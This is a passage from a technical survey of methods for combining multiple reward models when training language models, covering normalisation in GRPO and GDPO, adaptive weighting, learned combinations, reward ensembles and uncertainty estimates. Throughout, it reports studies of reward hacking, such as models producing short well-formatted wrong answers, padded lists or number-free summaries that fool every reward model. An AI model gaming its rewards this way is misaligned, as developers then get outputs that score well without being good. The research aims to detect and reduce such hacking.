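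Summing first also discards information about which rewards an answer earned. Suppose an answer to a mathematics problem earns one point for a correct result and one for the required format. Of four answers, the first is correct but badly formatted, the second and third are well formatted but wrong, and the fourth fails both tests. The first three each total one point, so the sum doesn't distinguish the correct answer from the two wrong ones.

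| Answer | Correct | Format | Sum | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

The first three totals are equal, so GRPO reinforces the correct answer and the two wrong ones by the same amount. The last column follows *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. The correctness scores have a mean of 0.25 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5 (dividing by one less than the number of answers), so the correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5 for correctness. The format scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so the correct answer gets −0.87 for format and a total of 0.63. A wrong but well-formatted answer gets −0.5 + 0.87 = 0.37.

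This is the same standardisation that Ichihara and colleagues use. GDPO also rescales all the advantages in a training batch. This keeps their size stable as the number of rewards grows, and leaves their order and any ties unchanged. Liu and colleagues also discuss groups of two answers. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Before the batch rescaling, GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

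*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves the general result that when rewards are summed before normalisation, an answer's advantage depends only on the weighted total of its scores, so every combination with the same total gets the same update. Normalising each reward separately generally gives these combinations different updates.

It does so by using a different weighted sum. Dividing a score by its standard deviation is the same as multiplying it by a weight, and in the four-answer group the weights are 1/0.5 = 2 for correctness and 1/0.58 = 1.73 for format. The correct answer scores higher because correct answers are rarer in this group than well-formatted ones. In a group of sixteen answers, a correctness score of 0 or 1 has a weight of 4 when one answer is correct, 1.9 when eight are, and 4 again when fifteen are. The weights therefore depend on how many answers in the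 group meet each requirement, and a trivial requirement gets a large weight when almost every answer meets it. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the related criticism that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards can interfere with one another during training.

Even with separate normalisation, every answer in a group can get the same advantage. If two of three answers are correct but badly formatted and the third is well formatted but wrong, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. Liu and colleagues present this pattern as a case where their method keeps the signal, but although the separate advantages are nonzero, their sum is zero.

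In experiments comparing GDPO with GRPO, normalising the rewards separately usually helped. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to call software tools, GDPO gave an average accuracy of 32.8% over five runs, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. The share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates some tied combinations. This gave similar accuracy but reduced correct formatting to 0%.

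On competition mathematics, with rewards for accuracy and for staying under 4,000 tokens, GDPO's largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on the AIME exam with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO left accuracy almost unchanged while cutting the share of answers over the length limit from 91.5% to 6.5%.

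Normalisation didn't solve the problem of one reward being easier to earn than another. With both methods, the model reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and accuracy fell at first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of over-long AIME answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised that model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, though the share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

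A later comparison found a smaller benefit. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of Qwen coding model on seven rewards, including whether the program ran, whether it passed every test and how fast it was. Average results on four coding benchmarks were almost the same for GDPO and GRPO at the three smaller sizes:

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
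|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

Their own method, CorrGRPO, still sums the rewards first but changes the divisor. The variance of a sum is the total of the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward with a large scale can account for most of it. In their worked example with three rewards and four answers, one reward supplies 91% of the total. CorrGRPO instead adds up the correlations between the rewards and divides by the square root of that total. This keeps the developer's weights, but it doesn't change which answers score above or below the group average. A reward with a large scale can therefore still determine which answers training reinforces, and the new divisor changes only how strongly training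 reinforces them.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Equal weights led to the failure that Yuan and colleagues call aggregation-induced reward hacking, in which a model learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training proceeds. It keeps a running average μᵢ of each reward, along with its standard deviation σᵢ and its latest change Δᵢ. With the default settings, the priority of reward i is

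Uᵢ = s(5(μ̄ − μᵢ)) · (1 + σᵢ/μᵢ) · s(−5Δᵢ),

where μ̄ is the average of the running averages and s(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth curve that stays close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large z. The first factor is large for rewards that lag behind the rest, the second for rewards that vary a lot, and the third for rewards that have stalled or fallen. The weights are proportional to the priorities, rescaled so that they average one.

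Suppose that 20% of answers are correct, 90% have the right format and 90% are short enough, that every score is either 0 or 1, and that these percentages have not changed recently. The formula gives correctness a weight of 2.73 and the other two rewards 0.14 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then earns 0.27, while a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.73. With equal weights, the wrong answer would earn more than the correct one.

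Yuan and colleagues trained on 10,000 mathematics problems with eight answers per prompt. They compared AMRP with equal weights and with two earlier adaptive rules, one that favours low-scoring rewards and one that favours fast-improving ones. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.7% with AMRP, against 51.2% for the better of the earlier rules, 37.5% for equal weights and 55.9% before training. However, format compliance was 70.2% with AMRP, compared with 94.4% under equal weights, and length control was lower by a similar amount. The unweighted average of the three scores was also higher under equal weights, 75.4 against 66.8. AMRP is the better method here only because accuracy matters more than format and length, which the equal weights did not reflect.

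Fixed weights of 1.5 on accuracy and 0.75 on each of the others raised accuracy only to 45.9%. When AMRP took the same numbers as starting preferences and adjusted them throughout training, accuracy reached 60.2%. The training algorithm also mattered. With equal fixed weights, accuracy reached 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a separate model to predict rewards. The drop to 37.5% therefore came from using equal weights with GRPO, not from the weighted sum alone.

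AMRP also helped on questions that required cited sources, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average reward for correctness and citation quality rose from 59.2 under equal weights to 75.6. The gains were about half a point for open-ended chat, where the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise and fall together.

The weights in AMRP reflect how training is going, so they can't indicate whether a reward deserves attention. The formula gives more weight to a difficult skill, but it does the same for a faulty scorer that gives low and erratic scores. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't check the rewards themselves.

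### Giving less weight to unreliable rules

If the scores are meant to predict a single overall judgement, a developer can weight each score by how well it predicts that judgement. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of reliability that needs no human labels. They had a language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, rate the answers in about 70,000 pairs against ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, they measured how often the model gave a higher rating to the answer people had preferred. They also calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is low when most ratings are the same and high when they spread evenly over the scale.

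Rules whose ratings had higher entropy predicted human preference less accurately. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one source dataset, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on both together. Li and colleagues suggest that evenly spread ratings resemble random guesses. ENCORE therefore weights rule k in proportion to exp(−H_k/2), where H_k is the rule's entropy, so a rule with one unit more entropy than another gets about 61% of the other's weight.

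On the safety tasks of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ENCORE's weights gave the better answer the higher score 88.5% of the time. Equal weights on the same ten rules reached 85.5%, and a neural network trained to set the weights reached 86.0%. With a different underlying model, ENCORE reached 83.1% and equal weights reached 77.7%.

The link between entropy and accuracy is an observation about these rules and this kind of rater. A scorer that ranked answers perfectly and spread its marks evenly from 1 to 10 would have the highest possible entropy, so ENCORE would give it the least weight. A rule that gave every answer the same mark would have zero entropy but couldn't help rank them. The paper's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it defines a maximally entropic rule as one that fails to rate correct answers above incorrect ones. Developers should check entropy against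 some human choices before relying on it.

ENCORE and AMRP can also weight the same reward in opposite ways. When its scores vary widely, ENCORE lowers its weight, treating the variation as a sign of a poor rater, while AMRP raises it, treating the variation as a sign that the model hasn't yet mastered the skill. Either interpretation may be right, and the variation alone isn't enough to tell which.

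### Learning the combination from trusted judgements

A developer with even a small set of trusted judgements can use them to fit the combination directly. MARTINI, a method from Sargood and colleagues, learns a function g that takes all of an output's scores and returns one number as a proxy for the true reward. The function can be a weighted sum or a small neural network, and the network can learn that a very high score is a bad sign, as it was for the padded medical explanation.

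If the trusted judgements are numbers, MARTINI fits g by minimising the average squared difference between g's output and the true reward. If they are rankings, it uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the candidates, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to the exponential of its combined score. MARTINI then fits g to make the observed rankings as probable as possible.

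However good the fit, some error remains if the scores leave out something that matters. Suppose half the explanations that score 6 for detail and 6 for confidence have a true quality of 10, and the other half have a true quality of 4 because they contain a factual error that neither scorer checks. The function g sees the same two numbers in both cases and must return the same result. The best it can do is 7, with a squared error of 9. In general,

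average squared error = V + average of (g − μ)²,

where μ is the average true reward of outputs with the same scores, and V is the average variance of the true reward among such outputs. More judgements or a more flexible function can shrink the second term. Only a new score that carries the missing information, such as a fact-checker's, can reduce V.

Sargood and colleagues connect this error to the outputs. When the tilt is weak, the KL divergence between the ideal distribution, tilted by the true reward, and the one tilted by g is approximately the average squared error divided by 2β². Reducing the prediction error therefore brings the outputs closer to the ideal, and a moderately accurate g can still improve them. Fitting g to rankings gives a weaker guarantee, because the function that best predicts rankings isn't always the one that best predicts the reward. The error is also averaged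 over the base model's outputs, so a low error is weak evidence that g is accurate on outputs the base model rarely produces, which strong optimisation tends to reach.

They tested MARTINI by steering generators during generation, without retraining them. In the image experiment, the true reward was a large model's score for how well an image matched its description, and the inputs were four scorers that needed less compute. They fitted a separate combination for each description, using 32 numerical scores or 128 rankings. The table shows the gap between the average true reward of the steered images and that of the ideal distribution, averaged over seven descriptions.

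| Steering reward | Gap with numerical scores | Gap with rankings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.51 | 7.51 |
| Equal weights | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| Best single scorer | 2.57 | 2.04 |
| MARTINI | 1.27 | 1.71 |

A weighted sum predicted held-out judgements better than a neural network here, so the gain came from better weights. Steering with equal weights was already much better than no steering. For every method, the researchers also picked the steering strength by comparing the results with images scored by the expensive judge, which may not be possible in practice.

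For text, the true reward was the output's predictability under a larger language model, and the inputs were two language-model scores, a grammar score, and a measure of word variety. A neural network gave the best fit to 256 numerical scores, and a weighted sum gave the best fit to 256 rankings of eight texts each. At a moderate steering strength, both versions came closer to the ideal distribution than the other methods. Stronger steering kept improving the distribution of true rewards, but the texts as a whole ended up further from the ideal than unsteered ones.

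In the third test, Sargood and colleagues fitted five computed scores to laboratory measurements of how strongly drug-like molecules bind to proteins, then used the combined score to steer a model that predicts how the two fit together. On 186 new complexes, 64.5% of predictions were both accurate and physically valid, compared with 61.8% when steering by physical plausibility alone. The share that were physically valid, accurate or not, fell from 98.3% to 91.8%.

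## Allowing for errors in the reward models

A weighted sum doesn't account for how reliable each score is. A score is much weaker evidence of an answer's quality if the reward model trained on no similar answers than if it trained on thousands. A developer can allow for this by representing an answer's reward as a probability distribution. This requires a way to estimate the distribution and a rule for converting it to the single number that training needs.

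Treating a gap between reward models' scores as a sign of error works only if the models are meant to measure the same thing. A helpfulness score and a safety score can differ even when both are correct.

### Estimating the distribution

Developers usually allow for these errors with a reward ensemble. They train several reward models for the same target, using different random seeds or different samples of the data, and treat the models' scores as draws from a distribution of possible rewards. If five models score an answer 3.9, 4, 4, 4 and 4.1, its reward is probably close to 4. Scores of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 have the same mean but are much weaker evidence that the reward is close to 4.

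The reward models need a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. Two models can agree on the difference in score between any two answers while one scores every answer 5 points higher. Their disagreement would then look large, and the minimum of their scores would always come from the lower-scoring model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this by adding a small multiple of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the training loss, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses the same correction and notes that developers often overlook it.

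A Bayesian output layer needs only one model. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of numbers z, its internal representation of the answer, by a list of weights θ and adds up the results. The Bayesian version keeps a normal distribution over θ instead of a single best value. In *RewardUQ*, the standard deviation of an answer's reward is then

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = aI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

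Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the chosen and rejected answers in a training pair, the sum runs over all pairs, I is the identity matrix, and a is the strength of an initial assumption that the weights are near zero. Suppose a = 1 and 100 training pairs differ by one unit of detail but never in humour. The diagonal entries of H are then 101 for detail and 1 for humour. An answer with one unit of detail has an uncertainty of √(1/101) ≈ 0.1, while an answer with one unit of humour has an uncertainty of 1, because the training pairs contain no information about whether people like humour.

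### Two effective rewards

When the reward r is known, the exponential tilt multiplies an answer's base probability by exp(r/β). When r is uncertain, a developer can average this factor over the possible rewards. The single reward that would produce the averaged factor is

r_high = β log E[exp(r/β)].

Hahami and colleagues derive the tilt by r_high from Bayes' rule. They shift the rewards so that the highest possible value is zero and treat exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer succeeds. The base model provides each answer's prior probability. Conditioning on success then gives the exponential tilt by r if r is known, and by r_high if it isn't. Drawing one reward model for each selection gives a different result, because it rescales each model's tilted probabilities to sum to one before averaging.

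The exponential function curves upwards, so high possible rewards raise the average factor more than low ones reduce it. r_high is therefore never below the mean reward, and training favours an answer more when its reward is uncertain. Favouring uncertain answers can be useful while developers are still collecting human judgements, because the model produces answers that are worth having people rate. With a fixed set of reward models, however, it encourages the model to produce the answers that those reward models judge least reliably.

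To guard against errors instead, imagine an opponent who chooses a new distribution Q for an answer's reward, to make the reward as low as possible. The opponent pays a penalty for moving away from the developer's estimate p. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

r_low = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)} = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

The proof uses the same step as the one for the exponential tilt. Let Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E[exp(−r/β)]. The opponent's total is then β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log C. The first term is zero when Q equals Q\* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is −β log C. This minimum is the cautious reward, and it is never above the mean reward, so an answer is penalized for uncertainty in its reward.

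Tilting by r_high uses the arithmetic mean of the factors exp(r/β). Tilting by the mean score uses their geometric mean, and tilting by r_low uses their harmonic mean, which small values dominate.

Suppose ten reward models score an answer, eight giving it 4 and two giving it 0. At β = 1 the factors are 54.6 and 1, with an arithmetic mean of 43.9 (r_high), a geometric mean of 24.5 (the mean reward) and a harmonic mean of 4.7 (r_low). A second answer, equally likely under the base model, gets 2 from all ten reward models, so its factor is 7.4 under every rule. After training, the first answer is 5.9 times as likely as the second under r_high, 3.3 times as likely under the mean reward and 0.63 times as likely under r_low.

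### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are limits or approximations of r_low. Expanding its formula gives

r_low = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

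where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ a measure of skew. As β grows, every term after the first vanishes and leaves the mean. As β shrinks, the opponent's changes become cheaper and r_low approaches the lowest score. With K models it is never more than β log K above that score. For a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero, so the mean minus σ²/(2β) is exact. This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

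For the disputed answer, the mean is 3.2, the minimum is 0 and the sample variance is 2.84. The table gives the effective rewards at three values of β.

| β | r_high | r_low, exact | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 3.78 | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | 3.94 | 0.40 | −2.49 |

At β = 10, the opponent raises the probability of a zero only from 20% to 27%, so r_low stays close to the mean. At β = 1, the probability rises to 93%. The variance formula is accurate at β = 10 and slightly too high at β = 1. At β = 0.25 it gives −2.49, which is impossible because none of the ten scores is below 0, so no weighted average of them can be either. The formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution, but these scores form two clusters, so it is accurate only when their spread is small compared with β.

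In this derivation, β both limits how far the language model moves from the base model and sets how much the developer distrusts the reward models. Hahami and colleagues use one value for simplicity and note that the two purposes could have different values. Using one value can greatly affect λ. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in some of their reinforcement-learning runs, and a KL penalty of 0.01 worked well in their experiments. With β = 0.01, the formula λ = 1/(2β) gives 50, which is 500 times as large. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a λ chosen by trial and error may make up for inaccurate variance estimates. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the formula in training.

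### Working with only a few models

Ensembles usually have three to ten members, which is too few to estimate the distribution well. The direct estimate of r_low is −β times the log of the average of exp(−rᵢ/β), where rᵢ is the score from member i. Because −log is convex, this estimate is too high on average.

Suppose that, of all the reward models a developer could train, 80% would score an answer 4 and 20% would score it 0. At β = 1, the answer's true cautious reward is 1.54. A developer who trains five of these models has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting none that score it 0, in which case the estimate is 4. Averaged over all ensembles of five, the estimate is 2.15. Training makes this overestimate worse, because it favours answers whose problems the ensemble happened to miss.

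The variance is also hard to estimate. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance computed from K models is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five models and 47% for ten. If the correct variance penalty is 1 point, estimates from five models typically range from about 0.3 to 1.7. Reducing the error to 10% would take 201 models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because skew and the later terms are even harder to estimate. Judging by the ten-model example, that advice seems safe only when β is large compared with the spread.

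The minimum has no multiplier to tune, but its strictness depends on the size of the ensemble. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Adding models therefore increases the penalty for disagreement, even though it also makes the mean more accurate.

### The first tests on language models

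Coste and colleagues borrowed the "gold" reward model design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They used it to compare pairs of answers written by a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, then trained five small reward models on the resulting labels, changing only the random seed. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

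They first used an ensemble of 44-million-parameter reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensemble rules improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under the mean rule as the number of answers grew, but not under the minimum rule or the variance penalty.

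In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking, but prevented it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the language model's final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the language model trained on their mean, but grew by only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had evidently pushed the language model towards answers that some of the reward models overrated. Ensembles of four and five gave similar results, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

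Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained language model would make similar mistakes. To test this, they pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each version for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and writing factually consistent news summaries. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

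The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the kind they had trained on, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more when choosing among new answers. Given 16 answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best one more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for dialogue. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate each other's choices, so an ensemble of them missed more errors than an ensemble of models with different pretraining.

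The researchers then compared ensembles of five reward models. For Reddit summaries, they used the largest reward models to choose the best of several candidates, and an even larger reward model compared the chosen summary with an ordinary output. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members didn't. The rule for combining the scores mattered less. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

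Even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent some reward hacking. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with little information contains few factual errors. All five members of each ensemble gave these outputs high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

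### Errors that every model shares

None of these rules can correct an error that all the models share, because it produces no disagreement. If all ten models score a padded answer 8, r_low is 8 at every value of β, whatever the answer's true quality.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a shared error matters. Suppose each of J models scores an answer as its true quality, plus an error c that all the models share, plus an independent error uⱼ of its own. Then

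variance of the ensemble mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

The shared error appears only in the first formula. With five models and Var(u) = 1, the average disagreement is 0.8 regardless of the shared error, but the variance of the ensemble's error is 0.2 with no shared error and 1.2 if Var(c) = 1. Adding more models cannot reduce this variance below Var(c).

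No analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. If an answer's true quality were 3 points lower and every model's error 3 points higher, the scores would not change. Detecting such an error therefore requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or a programmed check.

The paper also gives a formula for how many independent models an ensemble is equivalent to. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, an ensemble of J models is equivalent to J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, four models are equivalent to 1.6, and no ensemble can exceed 2. In a test with real judge models, four were equivalent to about 1.5. That figure may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another judge model, and any mistake by that judge counts as an error shared by all four.

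The effective number of independent models matters because searching through more answers finds larger errors. If errors average zero for each prompt and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ensemble overstates the reward of the best-scoring of K candidates by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. With v = 1, this limit is 2.1 for 10 candidates and 3.7 for 1,000. Compared with one model, four independent models would halve the limit, but an ensemble equivalent to 1.5 independent models would reduce it by only 18%.

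*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) proves a similar result for training with a KL penalty. It considers reward models drawn independently from a training process, such as repeated runs with different seeds. As the ensemble grows, a language model optimised for the mean score approaches the true-reward performance of one optimised for the average reward that the process would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, performance approaches the best possible for that KL penalty. Otherwise, the error they share remains however many are added. A smaller β amplifies this error, because an error of 2 points multiplies an answer's probability by e² ≈ 7.4 at β = 1 and by e⁴ ≈ 55 at β = 0.5.

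Using reward models from different companies should make their errors less similar, but it hasn't been enough to stop reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model to solve mathematics problems, using the average judgement of four evaluators as the reward. Three were fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, and the fourth was the Qwen model itself, which was still being trained. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Letting the model judge its own answers may have contributed to this, but its judgements supplied only a quarter of the reward.

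Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining five judges on grade-school math problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each rule picked one. The table shows how often each rule's chosen answer was correct on 120 test problems.

| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |
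| Weights based on how the judges' errors vary together | 10.8% |

The ensemble rules' results differed by only a single problem, so no rule was reliably better than the plain mean. Averaged over all the judges, using five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and substantially reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality. The language model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the test had little power to separate the rules. Still, the results agree with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that an ensemble helps and that the choice of rule matters much less. Coste and colleagues found a clear advantage for cautious rules over the mean, but their experiment used artificial preferences and reversed a quarter of the labels.

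Measuring the shared error directly is difficult. A developer can subtract a trusted judge's score from each ensemble score, but this adds the judge's own error to the result. Afrin and Shihab propose using two trusted judges whose errors are unrelated. The developer subtracts each judge's scores from the ensemble's and takes the covariance of the two sets of differences, so the judges' errors cancel. The method worked in simulations, but on real open-ended prompts the two judges' rankings had a correlation of −0.21, so they could hardly both have been good measures of quality. On mathematics problems, where a program could check the final answer, the researchers used 80 pairs of answers and estimated that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

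### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Running five large reward models on every answer takes a lot of computation. An ensemble can use less if its members share most of the network and each has only its own output layer, or "head". In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three heads performed about as well in reinforcement learning as three separate reward models, and it needed only one pass through the training data, while the separate models had three each. Another option, which takes more computation, is to give each member a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights spread through the network. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of earlier work, reports that ensembles of adapters reduced reward hacking more than ensembles of heads. In both designs the members share their pretraining, so they probably also share many of the errors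 that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

Another method averages the weights of several trained reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Weight averaging can make a reward model more reliable on unfamiliar answers. But the averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. The method can therefore replace the mean rule, but not the minimum or the variance penalty.

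A single model can also learn to output a distribution. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by extending the Bradley–Terry formula from fixed rewards to uncertain ones. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use quantiles instead. Their reward model is trained on numerical ratings and predicts a series of values that the rating is increasingly likely to fall below. The middle value is the reward. The researchers then use held-out answers to work out how many of the gaps between neighbouring values an interval must span to contain 90% of the actual ratings. A wide interval for a new answer indicates an unreliable reward.

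The intervals were tested by taking the half of the test answers for which each method was most confident and measuring how much of the variation in ratings its predictions explained. The first row of the table uses a random half instead. The dropout method scores each answer several times, with random parts of one network switched off each time, and uses the variation in the scores to estimate uncertainty.

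| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Quantile model | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The quantile model did best on all three datasets, but better predictions also improve the score on this measure, so the gain may not come entirely from better estimates of uncertainty. The experiments test only the prediction of ratings, and Pan and colleagues leave a broader evaluation of reinforcement learning to future work. The 90% figure also depends on new answers resembling the held-out ones, which becomes less likely as training changes the language model.

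They also propose using the intervals in GRPO. Their formula multiplies an answer's advantage by s²/(s² + nᵢ²), where s² is the estimated variance of the true rewards in the group and nᵢ² is the variance implied by the answer's interval. In their example, a padded answer wrongly gets a reward of 20 and raises the group's average to 9, so a good answer with a reward of 8 has a negative advantage. The multiplier shrinks the padded answer's advantage almost to zero. But the formula uses the ordinary group average, so training still makes the good answer less likely.

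*RewardUQ* compared ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout and the Bayesian output layer on Qwen3 models of different sizes, and found that no method was best in every setting. The starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the ensemble of heads, which leave the rest of the network unchanged, did much better when they started from a model already trained extensively as a reward model. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

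The study also measured calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives answers an 80% chance of winning, people choose those answers 80% of the time. For the two model sizes examined in detail, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was below 10 percentage points for every method. These tests used a standard set of comparisons, so they don't show whether the estimates stay accurate on answers from a language model that has been trained to score highly.

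Better labels could improve calibration. A rater who is 51% sure that the first answer is better usually gives the same label as one who is 99% sure. Hahami and colleagues recommend recording how confident each rater is and training the reward model to predict it, for example by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and recorded probabilities.

Even a well-calibrated distribution can be wide, either because the reward model has seen too few similar answers or because people want different things. More data would narrow it only in the first case. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward in both cases, when an ensemble's estimates differ and when human ratings vary. This cut reward hacking by 93.6% in GridWorld, a set of simple simulated environments. A chatbot trained this way would get less reward for any answer its users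 disagree about. In the slow laptop example, the penalty would apply to both the short and the long answer, favouring a medium-length one that is nobody's first choice.

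## Choosing one reward model at a time

Every ensemble rule needs a score from every reward model. A developer can instead call one reward model for each prompt or batch of prompts. With eight reward models of similar size, this removes seven-eighths of the scoring work.

Choosing one reward model at a time also keeps contradictory scores out of the same training step. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) compared how four reward models ranked pairs of answers to exam questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.77 between the two that were best at reasoning, but only 0.43 between one of these and the weakest. Averaging in a reward model that is poor at a task can make the combined score less accurate.

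Some reward models are more reliable in one field than in another. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, tested four small ones on pairs of answers that at least one of the four judged correctly. One picked the better answer in 90% of the mathematics pairs but only 78% of the factual ones. Another was right on 81% of the mathematics pairs and 84% of the factual ones. Using the first for mathematics and the second for facts would be more accurate than using either one for both.

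Price can also guide the choice. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a cheap reward model by default and sends a pair of answers to an expensive language-model judge only when the cheap model is uncertain. On reward-model benchmarks, this did better than sending random pairs to the judge at the same cost. However, the method never sends the judge the pairs that the cheap model gets wrong with confidence.

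### Learning from the training loss

If a developer knows which reward model suits which task, a fixed assignment is enough, as in Nvidia's pipelines. Otherwise, the developer needs a method that learns which model to use during training. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and sees only the payout from the machine just played. Playing the best machine so far earns money now, but trying the others may reveal a better one. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets some information before each choice.

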